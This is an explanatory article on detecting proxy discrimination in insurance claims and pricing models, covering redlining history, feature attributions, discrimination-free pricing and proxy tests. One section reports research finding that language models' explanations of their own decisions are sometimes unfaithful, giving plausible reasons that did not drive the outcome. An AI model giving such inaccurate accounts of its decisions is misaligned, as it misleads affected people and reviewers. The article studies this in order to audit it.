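# Using Explanations to Detect Learned Proxy Bias

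## Redlining, proxies and the reasons given for a denial

Lenders, employers and insurers increasingly use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a payout. Anti-discrimination law forbids them to base many of these decisions on protected characteristics such as race or sex. A model can discriminate without receiving those characteristics if it uses proxies, which are permitted inputs, such as a postcode, that carry information about them. One way to look for proxy use is to check whether the reasons given for a model's decisions match the factors that actually determined them.

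Suppose a storm damages the roof of a house, the owner files a claim on her home insurance, and the insurer's model denies it. The letter gives one reason, "historical claim patterns in this area". The phrase does not mention race, and local claims data is obviously useful for setting prices. But whether a claim is valid depends on whether the storm damaged the roof and whether the policy covers the damage. Her neighbours' earlier claims settle neither question. At most they could justify a closer look, for instance if a fraud ring had been operating on the street.

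There is little evidence on claims decisions of this kind. In *Redlined*, a study of home insurance prices, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) say they lack information on how insurers may already be using AI in underwriting and claims. Most research on models and the reasons given for their decisions comes from lending and hiring, and it applies to the roof claim only by analogy.

### Redlining in lending and insurance

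Redlining means refusing loans or insurance to whole neighbourhoods, or offering them on worse terms, historically in places where minorities lived. It was federal policy in American mortgage lending. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured home loans, began redlining in 1934, its first year, according to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023). Its staff held that no loan was economically sound if Black people lived in the neighbourhood or might move there, and its 1938 manual warned of "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". An applicant with sound finances could be denied a loan because of the property's address. The Fair Housing Act outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968.

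Property insurers also redlined neighbourhoods. *Meeting the Insurance Crisis of Our Cities* (1968), a report by the President's National Advisory Panel on Insurance in Riot-Affected Areas, printed extracts from large insurers' underwriting guides. One guide advised staff to keep "a red line around the questionable areas" on office maps. A New York broker told the panel about "K.O. areas", short for knock-out, where companies did not want business. The panel found that many companies judged an application by the neighbourhood instead of the building. When it asked for their losses in those neighbourhoods, the companies had virtually no separate figures.

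Insurers at the time gave reasons similar to the one in the invented letter. The Chicago Fed's *How FAIR Plans Confronted Redlining in America* (2023) recounts that they often cited "environmental hazards", meaning dangers outside the owner's control such as crime or flooding, and sometimes turned down entire neighbourhoods on those grounds, including houses with little exposure to any such danger. The Boston Plan, which inspected houses individually, began in 1960 in Roxbury, a district that the industry had rejected as a whole. By August 1967 it had received around 25,000 requests for inspection, and only 2,040 applications had ended in refusal. A 1979 report to the US Commission on Civil Rights found that the absence of private insurers from a Chicago ZIP code correlated more strongly with its minority share than with fire, theft, the age of housing or income.

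The best-known lawsuit over insurance redlining came from Richmond, Virginia. With funding from the federal housing department (HUD), the fair-housing group Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME) tested the insurer Nationwide using pairs of houses that were alike in almost every respect, except that one was in a mostly white neighbourhood and the other in a mostly Black one. Black and white testers posed as homeowners and asked for cover (HUD, 1998). In seven of 15 tests, the white testers got a quote and the Black testers did not (Insurance Journal, 2000). HOME also found that Nationwide had labelled every ZIP code with a substantial minority population undesirable, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Housing Opportunities Made Equal a/k/a HOME v. Nationwide Insurance*.

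A jury awarded HOME $100.5 million in 1998. The Virginia Supreme Court overturned the award in January 2000, holding that HOME was not an injured party and could not sue, but then withdrew its opinion, a rare step, to rehear the case. Nationwide settled in April 2000, reportedly paying HOME $17.5 million. Because the court had based its withdrawn opinion on HOME's right to sue, it never decided whether the ZIP-code labels broke the law. The tests are still a good model for anyone reviewing an algorithm, because they kept the house constant and changed the neighbourhood.

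Insurance prices still differ between neighbourhoods. Cornelissen and colleagues compared quotes for an identical house, owner and policy across 32,978 ZIP codes. Quotes averaged 16 per cent higher where Black households were the largest group than where white households were. The gap was still 10 per cent after the researchers allowed for state, environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and cost of claims. So local claims patterns, the reason given in the invented letter, do not explain the whole gap. The study's publisher, the Consumer Federation of America, is an advocacy group, and the remaining gap could reflect some risk that the controls miss. The study still gives a reviewer grounds to question "the area" as a stated reason.

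### Proxy discrimination

An insurer that deliberately avoids Black neighbourhoods and one whose model has learned to mark down certain postcodes could send the same denial letter. The law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination in a way that covers both. Under their definition, a neutral-looking practice qualifies when it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so.

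Their own example shows why the second condition matters. A life insurer's model sets higher premiums for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA variants, genetic variants that predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family connection to those cancers. The model therefore discriminates by proxy on genetic information, but probably not on race, even if Black customers pay most of the extra cost. A statistical check can distinguish the two. Group membership would probably stop predicting claims if genetic data were added to the model, but it would predict them as well as before if race were added instead.

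The same check applies to the roof claim. If the area's claims history predicts the model's target just as well after race is added to the data, the history is measuring something else, perhaps old wiring or frequent hail. It is then not a proxy for race, though Black owners may still face more denials. If its predictive power falls after race is added, some of that power came from race.

Deleting the race column does not prevent this. Training adjusts a model to predict the target as well as possible, without any theory of why an input should matter. When race is missing, inputs that correlate with it pick up some of the predictive weight it would have carried. Deleting the postcode too moves that weight to less obvious inputs. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that a model without genetic test results could use television habits, spending and location data as proxies.

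They call this outcome virtually inevitable, but only where the protected characteristic predicts the target in a way that no other available data captures more directly. The gene for Huntington's disease meets this condition because it causes the disease. Sex meets it in car insurance as long as insurers cannot easily measure careful driving. Sex would not meet it in hiring for a job that needs tall people, because an employer can record height, and a model that uses height would not need a proxy for sex.

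In a model that predicts home insurance losses, race may well work like sex in the height example, in which case better data on roofs and wiring would fix the problem. An insurer could make the same argument about a model trained on past claims decisions, but it is much less convincing there. If adjusters used to treat Black neighbourhoods more harshly, race helps to predict their decisions, however good the data on roofs.

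US law applies two theories to such cases. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and a company that picks a proxy for that purpose is still liable. Evidence of intent is seldom as plain as an instruction quoted in Gregory Squires's *The Return of Insurance Redlining* (Social Policy, 2026). In 1986, a sales manager at American Family told an agent to stop selling policies to so many Black customers.

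A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The person suing must show that a neutral rule harms one group more than others, and the company must then justify the rule as a business necessity. Even if it does, the company can still lose if a less discriminatory rule would serve the same purpose. Whether a homeowner can bring this kind of claim against an insurer depends on the statute and the state.

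Most courts and commentators hold that a model cannot intend anything, so a proxy that emerged in training usually raises a question of disparate impact. Prince and Schwarcz make an exception for a company that knows its model is discriminating and keeps using it. The wording of the denial letter therefore has some legal weight, because a company will find it harder to claim ignorance once its staff have seen "this area" in a run of denials and know who lives there.

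### Kinds of explanation

Several quite different processes could have produced the words "historical claim patterns in this area", and in some of them the model that made the decision wrote none of the text.

A feature attribution measures how much each input moved one prediction. Separate software computes it from the model, most often with a method called SHAP. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a version for loan denials. This version starts with an approved applicant's data, replaces it one block at a time with the rejected applicant's data, and records each change in the model's score. It then averages each block's changes over the possible orders of replacement.

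Suppose an approved claim has a denial score of 0.20, the roof claim has a score of 0.70, and the two differ only in area claims history and roof age. Replacing the approved claim's area history with the roof claim's raises the score to 0.55, and then replacing the roof age raises it to 0.70. In the other order, roof age raises the score to 0.30 and area history raises it to 0.70. Averaged over the two orders, area history accounts for 0.375 of the 0.50 gap and roof age for 0.125. The factor with the largest contribution, here area history, becomes the leading candidate for the stated reason.

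These numbers are less objective than they look. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which grouping ages into ranges makes age appear less important for the same person under the same model. Whoever prepares the data can therefore make an awkward factor look less important without changing the decision.

A reason code is a standard category for a denial, such as "collateral" or "other". People write the list of codes in advance, and a rule picks from it. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) describes the US credit rules, whose sample reasons include "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". One method that the official commentary accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. Comparing the applicant with a successful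 one instead can yield different reasons for the same denial. With either method, the company writes the reasons, and a factor with no code on the list cannot appear under its own name.

A language model that makes a decision can also write the explanation for it. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, comes early enough to influence the decision. However, *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments showing that written reasoning does not always cause the answer that follows it.

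An explanation written after a decision cannot have influenced it. Sometimes the language model that made the decision also writes the explanation, when asked for its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the model produces this explanation through the same text-generating process as the decision, without access to information about how that process ran. The law firm Debevoise goes further in *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), saying that the explanation is almost certainly inaccurate, though a human loan officer may not know all of her own reasons either.

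In other systems, a second model writes the explanation. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), a language model receives the three largest SHAP values from another model's decision and turns them into a narrative for the person concerned. Its instructions also list that person's protected characteristics, which the deciding model did not use.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

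A faithful explanation names the factors that drove the decision, whereas a plausible one only has to sound reasonable to its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from other qualities of an explanation and to treat it as a matter of degree.

Suppose tests show that changing the postcode reverses the invented denial, while changing the damage report has no effect. A faithful explanation would read, "The rate of past claims in this postcode led to the denial, and the damage report made no difference." A plausible but unfaithful one would read, "The photographs show gradual wear, which the policy does not cover." Most people would prefer the explanation about wear because it concerns the actual roof and sounds like the work of a competent adjuster. It would probably end the inquiry. The original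 phrase about the area is vague, but it is closer to the faithful explanation and gives a reviewer something to follow up.

The same danger exists in credit, where American law requires lenders to give reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that if those reasons don't have to be faithful, a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

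We don't yet know how often language models explain themselves faithfully, and Debevoise's description of their explanations as "almost certainly" inaccurate is too strong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to an input would change their own answer, then made the edits. The answer changed 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among proprietary models. Explanations are therefore informative on average, but this is weak evidence about the explanation for any one denial, and weaker evidence about a factor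 that a company would rather not see in writing.

Even a faithful explanation that listed every input behind the invented model's decision would not include race, because the model never received race as an input. To find out whether the postcode's claims history was a proxy for race, a reviewer needs facts from outside the explanation, starting with who lives in the postcode and how the model treats similar roofs elsewhere.

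## How a model learns to treat location as a stand-in for race

A claims model learns from a table of past claims. Each row describes one claim, with entries for the damage, the policy, the house and the area. The last column, the label, holds the outcome the model has to predict. Training fits the model's weights to these labels.

When an insurer trains a model to automate its adjusters' work, the label is the adjuster's decision, say 1 for denied and 0 for paid. The label records that decision even when it was wrong, so an invalid claim that nobody investigated counts as paid, and a valid claim that an adjuster rejected counts as denied.

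The area appears in the table as a postcode or, as in the invented letter, as a summary of earlier claims nearby. If adjusters denied a larger share of claims in one area than in another, the area helps predict the label, so training gives it some weight. Even a small weight can decide a claim. Suppose the model denies every claim that scores above 0.50, and being in one area rather than the other adds 0.05 to the score. A roof claim with blurry photographs might score 0.47 in the favoured area and be paid, while the same claim would score 0.52 in the other area and be denied. A feature attribution comparing the two would assign the whole difference to the area's history. "Historical claim patterns in this area" would then be a faithful explanation, but the owner would still not know what the pattern was.

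### Three meanings of a local claims pattern

The pattern could come from a real local hazard, such as frequent hail, old wiring or a fraud ring, in which case the area's history is some evidence about the claim.

An area may also have more denials on record because its claims were investigated more heavily in the past, even if they were no worse than anyone else's. Adjusters find invalid claims only where they look, and they make their mistakes there too. Carrier Management (2019) reported on a lawsuit that made this kind of allegation against State Farm. The suit quoted a remark that there was "a lot of fraud" on the South Side of Chicago, and alleged that the remark accurately described how the company viewed and treated claims from the city's majority-Black ZIP codes. The judge let the case continue.

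The area could instead be a stand-in for the residents' race. If adjusters were harsher with minority claimants wherever they lived, a claimant's area would help predict the adjusters' decisions because it helps predict the claimant's race.

Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a model is flagging by area or by something closer to race. In a later case, *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners allege that the company's claims-processing algorithms flag their claims for more scrutiny than those of white policyholders, according to *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. Either kind of flagging could produce such a disparity. Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reports that a federal judge dismissed some of the legal claims but allowed others, finding a plausible connection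 between the company's policy and the racial disparities. In both lawsuits the judges ruled on whether the allegations were strong enough to proceed, not on whether they were true.

### One record, three histories

An invented example shows how similar the records can look. Areas A and B each produce 1,000 claims. Minority households make 70 per cent of the claims in A and 10 per cent in B. In both areas, 10 per cent of claims are invalid. Adjusters recognise every invalid claim they investigate, but also wrongly deny 5 per cent of the valid ones. The company pays every claim that nobody investigates. Every 100 investigations therefore produce 10 correct denials and 4.5 wrongful ones, a denial rate of 14.5 per cent.

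Suppose first that adjusters chose claims by area, investigating 60 per cent in A and 20 per cent in B. They denied 87 claims in A and 29 in B, so the recorded denial rates are 8.7 and 2.9 per cent. A model trained on this record learns that a claim from A is three times as likely to be denied. But each area had 100 invalid claims. The adjusters caught 60 of them in A and 20 in B, and they wrongly denied 27 valid claims in A and nine in B. The labels are therefore biased by area, and a model that fits them perfectly reproduces the bias.

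If adjusters instead chose by race, investigating 80 per cent of minority claims and 20 per cent of all others in both areas, they would investigate 620 claims in A and 260 in B, and the denial rates would be about 9.0 and 3.8 per cent. The record would look much as it did before, even though the adjusters ignored the area.

A real difference in hazard between the areas could produce the same pattern. If adjusters had investigated 40 per cent of claims in both areas, and 17.6 per cent of claims in A and 2.4 per cent in B had been invalid, the rates would again have been 8.7 and 2.9 per cent.

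More detailed records can distinguish between these histories. The insurer could begin by comparing denial rates among investigated claims alone. Under either kind of uneven scrutiny, adjusters denied 14.5 per cent of these claims in both areas. Under the real hazard, they denied 21.7 per cent in A and 7.3 per cent in B. This comparison works in the example because adjusters chose which claims to investigate without regard to their merits. Real adjusters pick suspicious claims, so an insurer would have to investigate a random sample in both areas to get a clear answer.

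Determining whether adjusters scrutinized claims by area or by race requires data on race. If they chose claims by race, they denied 11.6 per cent of minority claims and 2.9 per cent of other claims in both A and B, and the gap between the areas disappears when people of the same race are compared. If they chose by area, the gap of 5.8 points remains within each racial group.

Choosing by area still harms minority claimants. Seven in eight of them live in A, so adjusters denied 8.0 per cent of their claims overall, against about 4.4 per cent of other people's. This was redlining if the company chose A because of who lived there, and the disparity could still raise a question of disparate impact if it had some other reason.

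The bias can also grow if an insurer uses the model's scores to decide where to send its investigators. If it sent them to every claim in A and none in B, the next year's recorded denial rates would be 14.5 per cent in A and zero in B, and a model retrained on those records would probably mark down A even more.

### Why leaving out race does not remove its influence

When a variable is left out of a model, inputs that correlate with it can take over its weight, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) illustrate this with an invented lending example in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*. Clerks set interest rates based on the applicant's salary and race, ignoring ZIP code. A model trained on their decisions with race included learns the clerks' rule. Without race, the model learns a rule based on salary and ZIP code, and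 the weight on ZIP code equals the old weight on race multiplied by the correlation between race and ZIP code. If that correlation is 0.5, the model penalises neighbourhood half as heavily as the clerks penalised race. This simple formula holds only because, in the example, salary is unrelated to race and the variables are on the same scale.

A more general formula appears in the work of Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*. Let x stand for the permitted inputs, d for a demographic group, and μ(x, d) for the best prediction available to someone who knows both. The best prediction from the permitted inputs alone is then

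μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x), summed over the groups d.

P(d | x) is the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to group d. An accurate model that does not use race therefore behaves as if it had estimated each person's race from the other inputs and weighted its predictions accordingly, though no step of the computation does this explicitly. In the version of the example where adjusters chose by race, the calculations for the two areas differ only in the weights. The prediction for area A is 0.7 × 11.6 + 0.3 × 2.9, or about 9.0 per cent, and the prediction for B is 0.1 × 11.6 + 0.9 × 2.9, or about 3.8 per cent.

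In 2019 Michigan barred car insurers from using ZIP codes, credit scores and certain other facts unrelated to driving. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* describes a later investigation with Outlier Media, which found that companies still charged the state's highest rates in the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents. The ban did not even out prices, though this doesn't prove that other inputs had replaced the ZIP code, since real differences in risk could also play a part.

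### A formula for taking race back out

The same researchers had already proposed a correction in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). It keeps the predictions for each group and replaces the weights:

h∗(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P∗(d), again summed over the groups d.

P∗(d) is a fixed set of weights, the same for every customer. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls each group's share of the whole population the most natural choice. The insurer trains a model with race included, computes its prediction for a customer as if they belonged to each group in turn, and averages the predictions using these weights. Because the weights no longer depend on x, a customer's address cannot change them.

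The researchers designed the formula for prices, but it also works for denial rates. Minority households make 40 per cent of the claims in the example. If adjusters chose by race, the formula gives 0.4 × 11.6 + 0.6 × 2.9, or about 6.4 per cent, for both areas. If they chose by area, the formula leaves the predictions unchanged, because the prediction in A is 8.7 per cent for both minority and other claimants, and so is the weighted average.

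| History behind the record | Denial rate in A and B | Denial rate among investigated claims | Prediction after the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| More invalid claims in A | 8.7% and 2.9% | 21.7% and 7.3% | 8.7% and 2.9% |
| More scrutiny of area A | 8.7% and 2.9% | 14.5% and 14.5% | 8.7% and 2.9% |
| More scrutiny of minority claimants | 9.0% and 3.8% | 14.5% and 14.5% | 6.4% and 6.4% |

The formula can remove only a difference that is attributed to race in the data. If the labels are biased by area, that bias is indistinguishable from a real hazard in the area, so the formula removes neither. It also does not correct wrongful denials. At 6.4 per cent, the two areas share the old scrutiny and its mistakes equally.

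There is also a practical obstacle, because the insurer has to collect customers' race and put it into a model before it can take race out, and many people find that hard to accept. John Yinger, an economist who made an early proposal of this kind for mortgages, told The Markup that including race means disparate treatment, while leaving it out probably means disparate impact. The Markup also describes a proposal to ask only some customers for their race, perhaps in return for a discount, and use a neural network to calculate the correction for everyone else.

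### Testing how much an input reveals

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a way for a company to test, before training a model, which of its inputs could act as proxies. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in their adoption.

The test divides an input's values into regions, such as single postcodes or bands of income, and finds the region where the share of people from the protected group is highest. It flags the input if that share reaches a threshold

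T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is the strength of evidence that the company requires. B is a Bayes factor. It says how many times more common a region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. In the worked example, π is 0.4, so the odds that a random claimant belongs to a minority are 2 to 3. Evidence of strength 3 raises those odds to 2 to 1, which makes T two thirds, or 0.67. Area A is 70 per cent minority, so the test flags the area as an input. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 87.5 per cent of minority claims come from A against 25 per cent of the others, a ratio of 3.5.

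The threshold varies with π so that small groups get equal protection. A fixed rule that flagged only regions where a group had a 95 per cent share would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for one that makes up 3 per cent. Sharma's test can flag a region where the group is a minority. In census data from California, people listed as "some other race" made up about 12 per cent of the records. The test flagged education as a proxy for that group because the group made up at least 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28 per cent.

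Sharma used B = 3 in the worked example, calling it the conventional level for evidence worth reporting, and B = 19 in tests on synthetic data. With B = 19, the threshold in the example would be 0.93 and area A would pass. Sharma lets the company choose B, so the company sets the standard for its own inputs. A regulator reading the result should ask for the value of B or, better, the Bayes factor of the most revealing region.

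An input can be flagged even when the model does not use it as a proxy. *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) gives two conditions for proxy discrimination in pricing. The permitted inputs must carry information about the protected characteristic, and the characteristic must make a difference to the predicted outcome when those inputs are held fixed. Sharma's test covers only whether an input carries the information, so it flags area A under all three histories in the table, including the one with a real hazard. Sharma prefers this because a definition tied to the outcome would make the same input a proxy in one model but not in another. For a reviewer, though, a flag is a reason to add race to the data and see how the input's predictive power changes.

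#### Revealing pockets

Companies often screen a model's inputs with a single measure of association, such as correlation with race. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two quantities across the whole population, so it can be close to zero even when some values of an input help predict race. Suppose minority families in a town mostly live in houses built in the 1950s, while older and newer houses mostly have white owners. A line fitted to race and year built would be nearly flat, yet you could infer a good deal about a family's likely race from knowing their house was built in 1955. A flexible model can treat those houses differently from the rest.

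Sharma generated synthetic inputs to compare the measures. For one input, the correlation was only 0.02, even though the protected group made up 78 per cent of the most revealing region and 20 per cent of the records overall. For another, the group's share rose steadily to a similar peak of 81 per cent, and the correlation was 0.57. Averages also give little weight to rare values. An input present in only one record in a hundred had a correlation of 0.16, although 74 per cent of the people who had it belonged to the group. But a search for revealing regions can turn up small ones that look revealing only by chance. Sharma recommends using a confidence interval to allow for this, and the company still has to decide how small a region may be.

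#### Weak proxies in combination

An input can pass the test and still contribute to a proxy. Take three inputs in the worked example, each with a value twice as common among minority claimants as among others. One such value raises the probability that a claimant belongs to a minority from 40 to 57 per cent, below the threshold of 67. Two together raise it to 73 per cent and three to 84, if the inputs are independent within each group. A company that tests its inputs one by one would approve all three. Sharma acknowledges this limit and suggests also checking the finished model for disparate impact. A language model may find such clues in free text, even in something as ordinary as the name of a university.

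Companies usually delete an input that fails a proxy test. Sharma proposes adjusting it instead, using a correction computed from the other inputs. In synthetic tests, all the adjusted proxies passed, and those that had been highly predictive kept 68 to 90 per cent of their benefit to accuracy. The method does not deal with what several inputs reveal together.

#### Estimated race

All of this assumes that the company knows people's race, which lenders seldom do. They usually estimate it, often with a method called BISG that combines a person's surname and address. Estimates make regions look more alike than they are. Suppose an estimator gives every minority claimant a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. The estimated minority share in area A is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent, which falls below the threshold. Sharma lowers the threshold to 63 per cent so that the test flags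 A again. But this only works if the estimator's errors are unrelated to the input being tested. BISG uses addresses, so its errors are related to ZIP code, and the remedy fails for the roof claim, where ZIP code is the input being tested.

### Proxy effects in insurance prices

Several researchers have recently measured proxy effects in insurance, mostly in premiums. Their results apply only partly to claims because pricing models predict losses rather than adjusters' decisions.

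Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, studied the check that compares an input's weight before and after race is added to the model. In the worked example, if adjusters decided claims by race, being in area A instead of B adds 5.2 points to the predicted denial rate before race is added and nothing afterward. If they decided by area, it adds 5.8 points whether or not the model includes race. Colorado's insurance regulators have taken up this comparison. The state passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers in 2021, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a 2023 draft rule that would require life insurers to test their use of outside consumer data for racial bias every year.

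According to Huang and Hooker, the usual version of the check is badly miscalibrated. A pricing algorithm gives the same customer the same price every time, and the regressions with and without race both use those prices. Most of their errors are therefore shared and cancel out when one result is subtracted from the other. The standard formula treats the two regressions as independent and adds their uncertainties, so a real shift can look like noise.

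Huang and Hooker tested both the standard and the corrected formula on quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The quotes were all for the same driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, at addresses in 923 ZIP codes. Mean premiums were $482 in ZIP codes with a non-white majority and $356 in the others. After adjusting for risk and for being in Chicago, the gap ranged from $34 to $158 a year across insurers. With the standard formula, they found proxy discrimination at none of the 34 companies. With the corrected formula, they found a statistically significant shift at all of them, and at 16 the shift exceeded the 10 per cent minimum they had set.

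These figures do not establish what any one insurer did. The 10 per cent minimum is a judgement, and the data shows the racial make-up of ZIP codes, not the race of customers. The quotes come from a 2017 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The industry disputed that investigation, arguing that state-wide loss figures are a poor substitute for each company's own risk model. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration. The jump from none to 34 still matters to anyone who relies on an insurer's clean audit, because it came entirely from changing the formula for the uncertainty.

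Lindholm and colleagues measure the size of the effect instead. They find the price closest to the insurer's own that avoids proxy discrimination. Such a price is a constant plus a weighted sum of the group predictions μ(x, d), with the same weights for everybody. Their measure, PD, runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in the insurer's prices that this closest price cannot reproduce. In the worked example, PD would be 1 if adjusters chose by race and 0 if they chose by area.

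The 2024 preprint of *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* describes a test on about 165,500 policy years of motor insurance data from a large multinational insurer. The insurer had recorded its customers' ethnicity, in five coded groups, but had not used it to set prices. For prices that ignored ethnicity, PD was 0.00277, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the variation. This small overall effect was concentrated among young drivers in group 1, the group that claimed most often. To get a sense of scale, the researchers raised that group's claim costs by 5.5 per cent in the model, and PD roughly doubled.

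They also traced the effect to particular inputs. The strongest contributor was covariate 17, whose real name they disguised for commercial reasons. One of its five levels applied to 17.1 per cent of group 1 and to no more than 1.8 per cent of any other group. This level is a revealing pocket of the kind Sharma's test is meant to find, with a Bayes factor above nine. Applying the discrimination-free formula brought PD to zero, as it must, but did not make prices equal across the groups. Ethnicity accounted for 6.4 per cent of the variation in prices before the correction and 5.3 per cent afterwards.

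Abootalebi and colleagues divide a change in price into two parts. Changing one of a customer's characteristics can alter the predicted cost for a customer of a given sex, which they call the direct effect. It can also alter the implied probability that the customer is a woman, which produces the proxy effect. They applied this method to about 172,600 European policies, with gender as the protected characteristic. The typical direct effect of changing one characteristic was 9.6 per cent of the mean premium, and the typical proxy effect was 0.24 per cent. One important characteristic had opposite direct and proxy effects. It was associated with fewer claims but also with being a woman, and women in this portfolio claimed slightly more often than comparable men.

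Gender is a mild test, however, because the permitted inputs predicted it only a little better than chance, whereas an address in a segregated city can predict race well. When Abootalebi and colleagues made the link between age and gender in a separate motor portfolio about ten times stronger than in the real data, the proxy effects also grew about tenfold.

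## Reviewing a single stated reason

Measurements like these need data on thousands of policies. Someone reviewing one denial, such as a claims supervisor, a regulator's examiner or the homeowner's lawyer, starts with a single sentence in a letter, but can still work out whether it supports the denial if they have the claim file and access to the model.

### A procedure for one denial

Suppose the damaged roof is in area A of the worked example.

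1. Name the factor cited. "Historical claim patterns in this area" is too vague to check, so the reviewer asks which pattern, which area and which years the company means. An answer such as "the share of claims denied in this postcode over the past five years" is either true or false. If nobody at the company can give an answer of that kind, the reason fails here.

2. Find the input that supplies it. The model might hold the number of past claims per house, the share that adjusters denied, or a risk score bought from a data vendor. These mean different things. A count of hail claims mostly reflects the weather, while a denial rate also reflects the adjusters' habits. If no input carries the area's claims history, the reason cannot describe the decision, and the reviewer has to look for a factor that the letter leaves out.

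3. Ask whether the input concerns this claim or only the neighbours. Some area data does concern the claim. A weather station's record for the day of the storm helps to show whether hail could have damaged this roof, and a denial that relied on it might be sound. The neighbours' past denials concern only the neighbours, and could at most justify an inspection.

4. Check the input's link to a protected characteristic. Sharma's test flags area A, where minority households make 70 per cent of the claims. Had their share been close to the 40 per cent they make overall, the area would have been a poor stand-in for race. The reviewer could then have set aside the suspicion of a racial proxy, though the denial might still be wrong.

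5. Ask what evidence would justify using the input, preferably before hearing what the company has to offer. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) points out that not every use of a proxy is discrimination and that business necessity may excuse some uses. Software can find the proxy, but a person has to judge whether its use is acceptable. If the company had investigated a random sample of claims in both areas and found more invalid ones in A, it could defend extra inspections there. To defend this denial it would need evidence about this house, such as an invoice from a contractor already caught faking storm damage. The area's recorded denial rate would not do, because heavier scrutiny in the past could have produced it.

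6. Change the input and rerun the case. The roof claim scored 0.70, and the model denies anything above 0.50. Suppose the approved claim used for comparison earlier came from area B. If the reviewer gives the roof claim area B's history and changes nothing else, the score falls to 0.30 and the model pays. If the reviewer changes only the roof's age, the score falls to 0.55 and the model still denies the claim. The area's history therefore decided the outcome, as the letter implied. Had the score stayed above 0.50 with area B's history, the letter would have given a reason that the denial did not depend on.

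The reviewer should change the postcode and everything calculated from it together, or another column may still reflect the old area. Even a careful rerun shows only that the area affected the score, not whether the cause was proxy bias, because the score would change just as much if area A simply had more hail.

In the invented case, the reason does not justify the denial because it describes only the neighbours, it reversed the outcome, and the company has no evidence about the house. The reviewer should withdraw the denial and send an inspector, and would have to do the same if everyone on the street were white. The reviewer cannot tell from one file whether the area's history is also a proxy for race, which is a separate question.

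### A formal test for proxies in one decision

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, propose a logical version of this review. Their method looks for facts that were enough to guarantee a decision, whereas rerunning a case shows which facts would change it.

An explanation here is a minimal set of facts about a person such that anyone who shares those facts gets the same decision. To find one, a program starts with all the facts and drops them one at a time. If the decision could then differ for someone who matches the remaining facts, the program restores the fact it just dropped. In the credit example, the ten facts about an applicant called Hawa shrink to four: her age, her account balance, the length of her last loan and the purpose of the new one. Dropping the facts in a different order can produce a different explanation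 for the same decision.

The same reasoning works for the roof claim if only area history and roof age vary. With area A's history, the model denies the claim whatever the roof's age (the score is 0.55 or 0.70), so area history is a complete explanation by itself. Roof age is not a complete explanation, because the same roof scores 0.30 with area B's history.

Earlier work by Darwiche and Hirth counted a decision as biased if changing the protected characteristic alone would reverse it. That test misses proxies, so Sonna and Grastien add background knowledge, meaning rules that hold for all real people. Their example uses a simplified set of German credit records in which no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car. A small neural network rates one man, Yahya, as a good risk. One explanation lists his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, his reason for borrowing (a car) and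 his marital status (single). It leaves out gender, but given that rule, it can apply only to men.

They call such an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination. If E is the explanation, K the background knowledge and p the protected characteristic, E qualifies when it does not mention p and

K ∧ E ⇒ p = v

for some fixed value v. In words, everyone real whom the explanation fits has the same protected characteristic. Neither being single nor wanting a car reveals gender in these records, but the two together do. The definition can therefore catch weak proxies in combination.

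Sonna and Grastien also prove that the older test can give different verdicts on two models that treat every real person identically. If someone changes an unbiased model's answer only for an applicant who cannot exist, such as Yahya's female twin, a single woman who wants a car, the model fails the test even though its answers for real applicants are unchanged. A rerun can have the same problem. If a reviewer moves the house to area B but leaves it ten minutes from area A's fire station, the model's answer may concern a house that could not exist.

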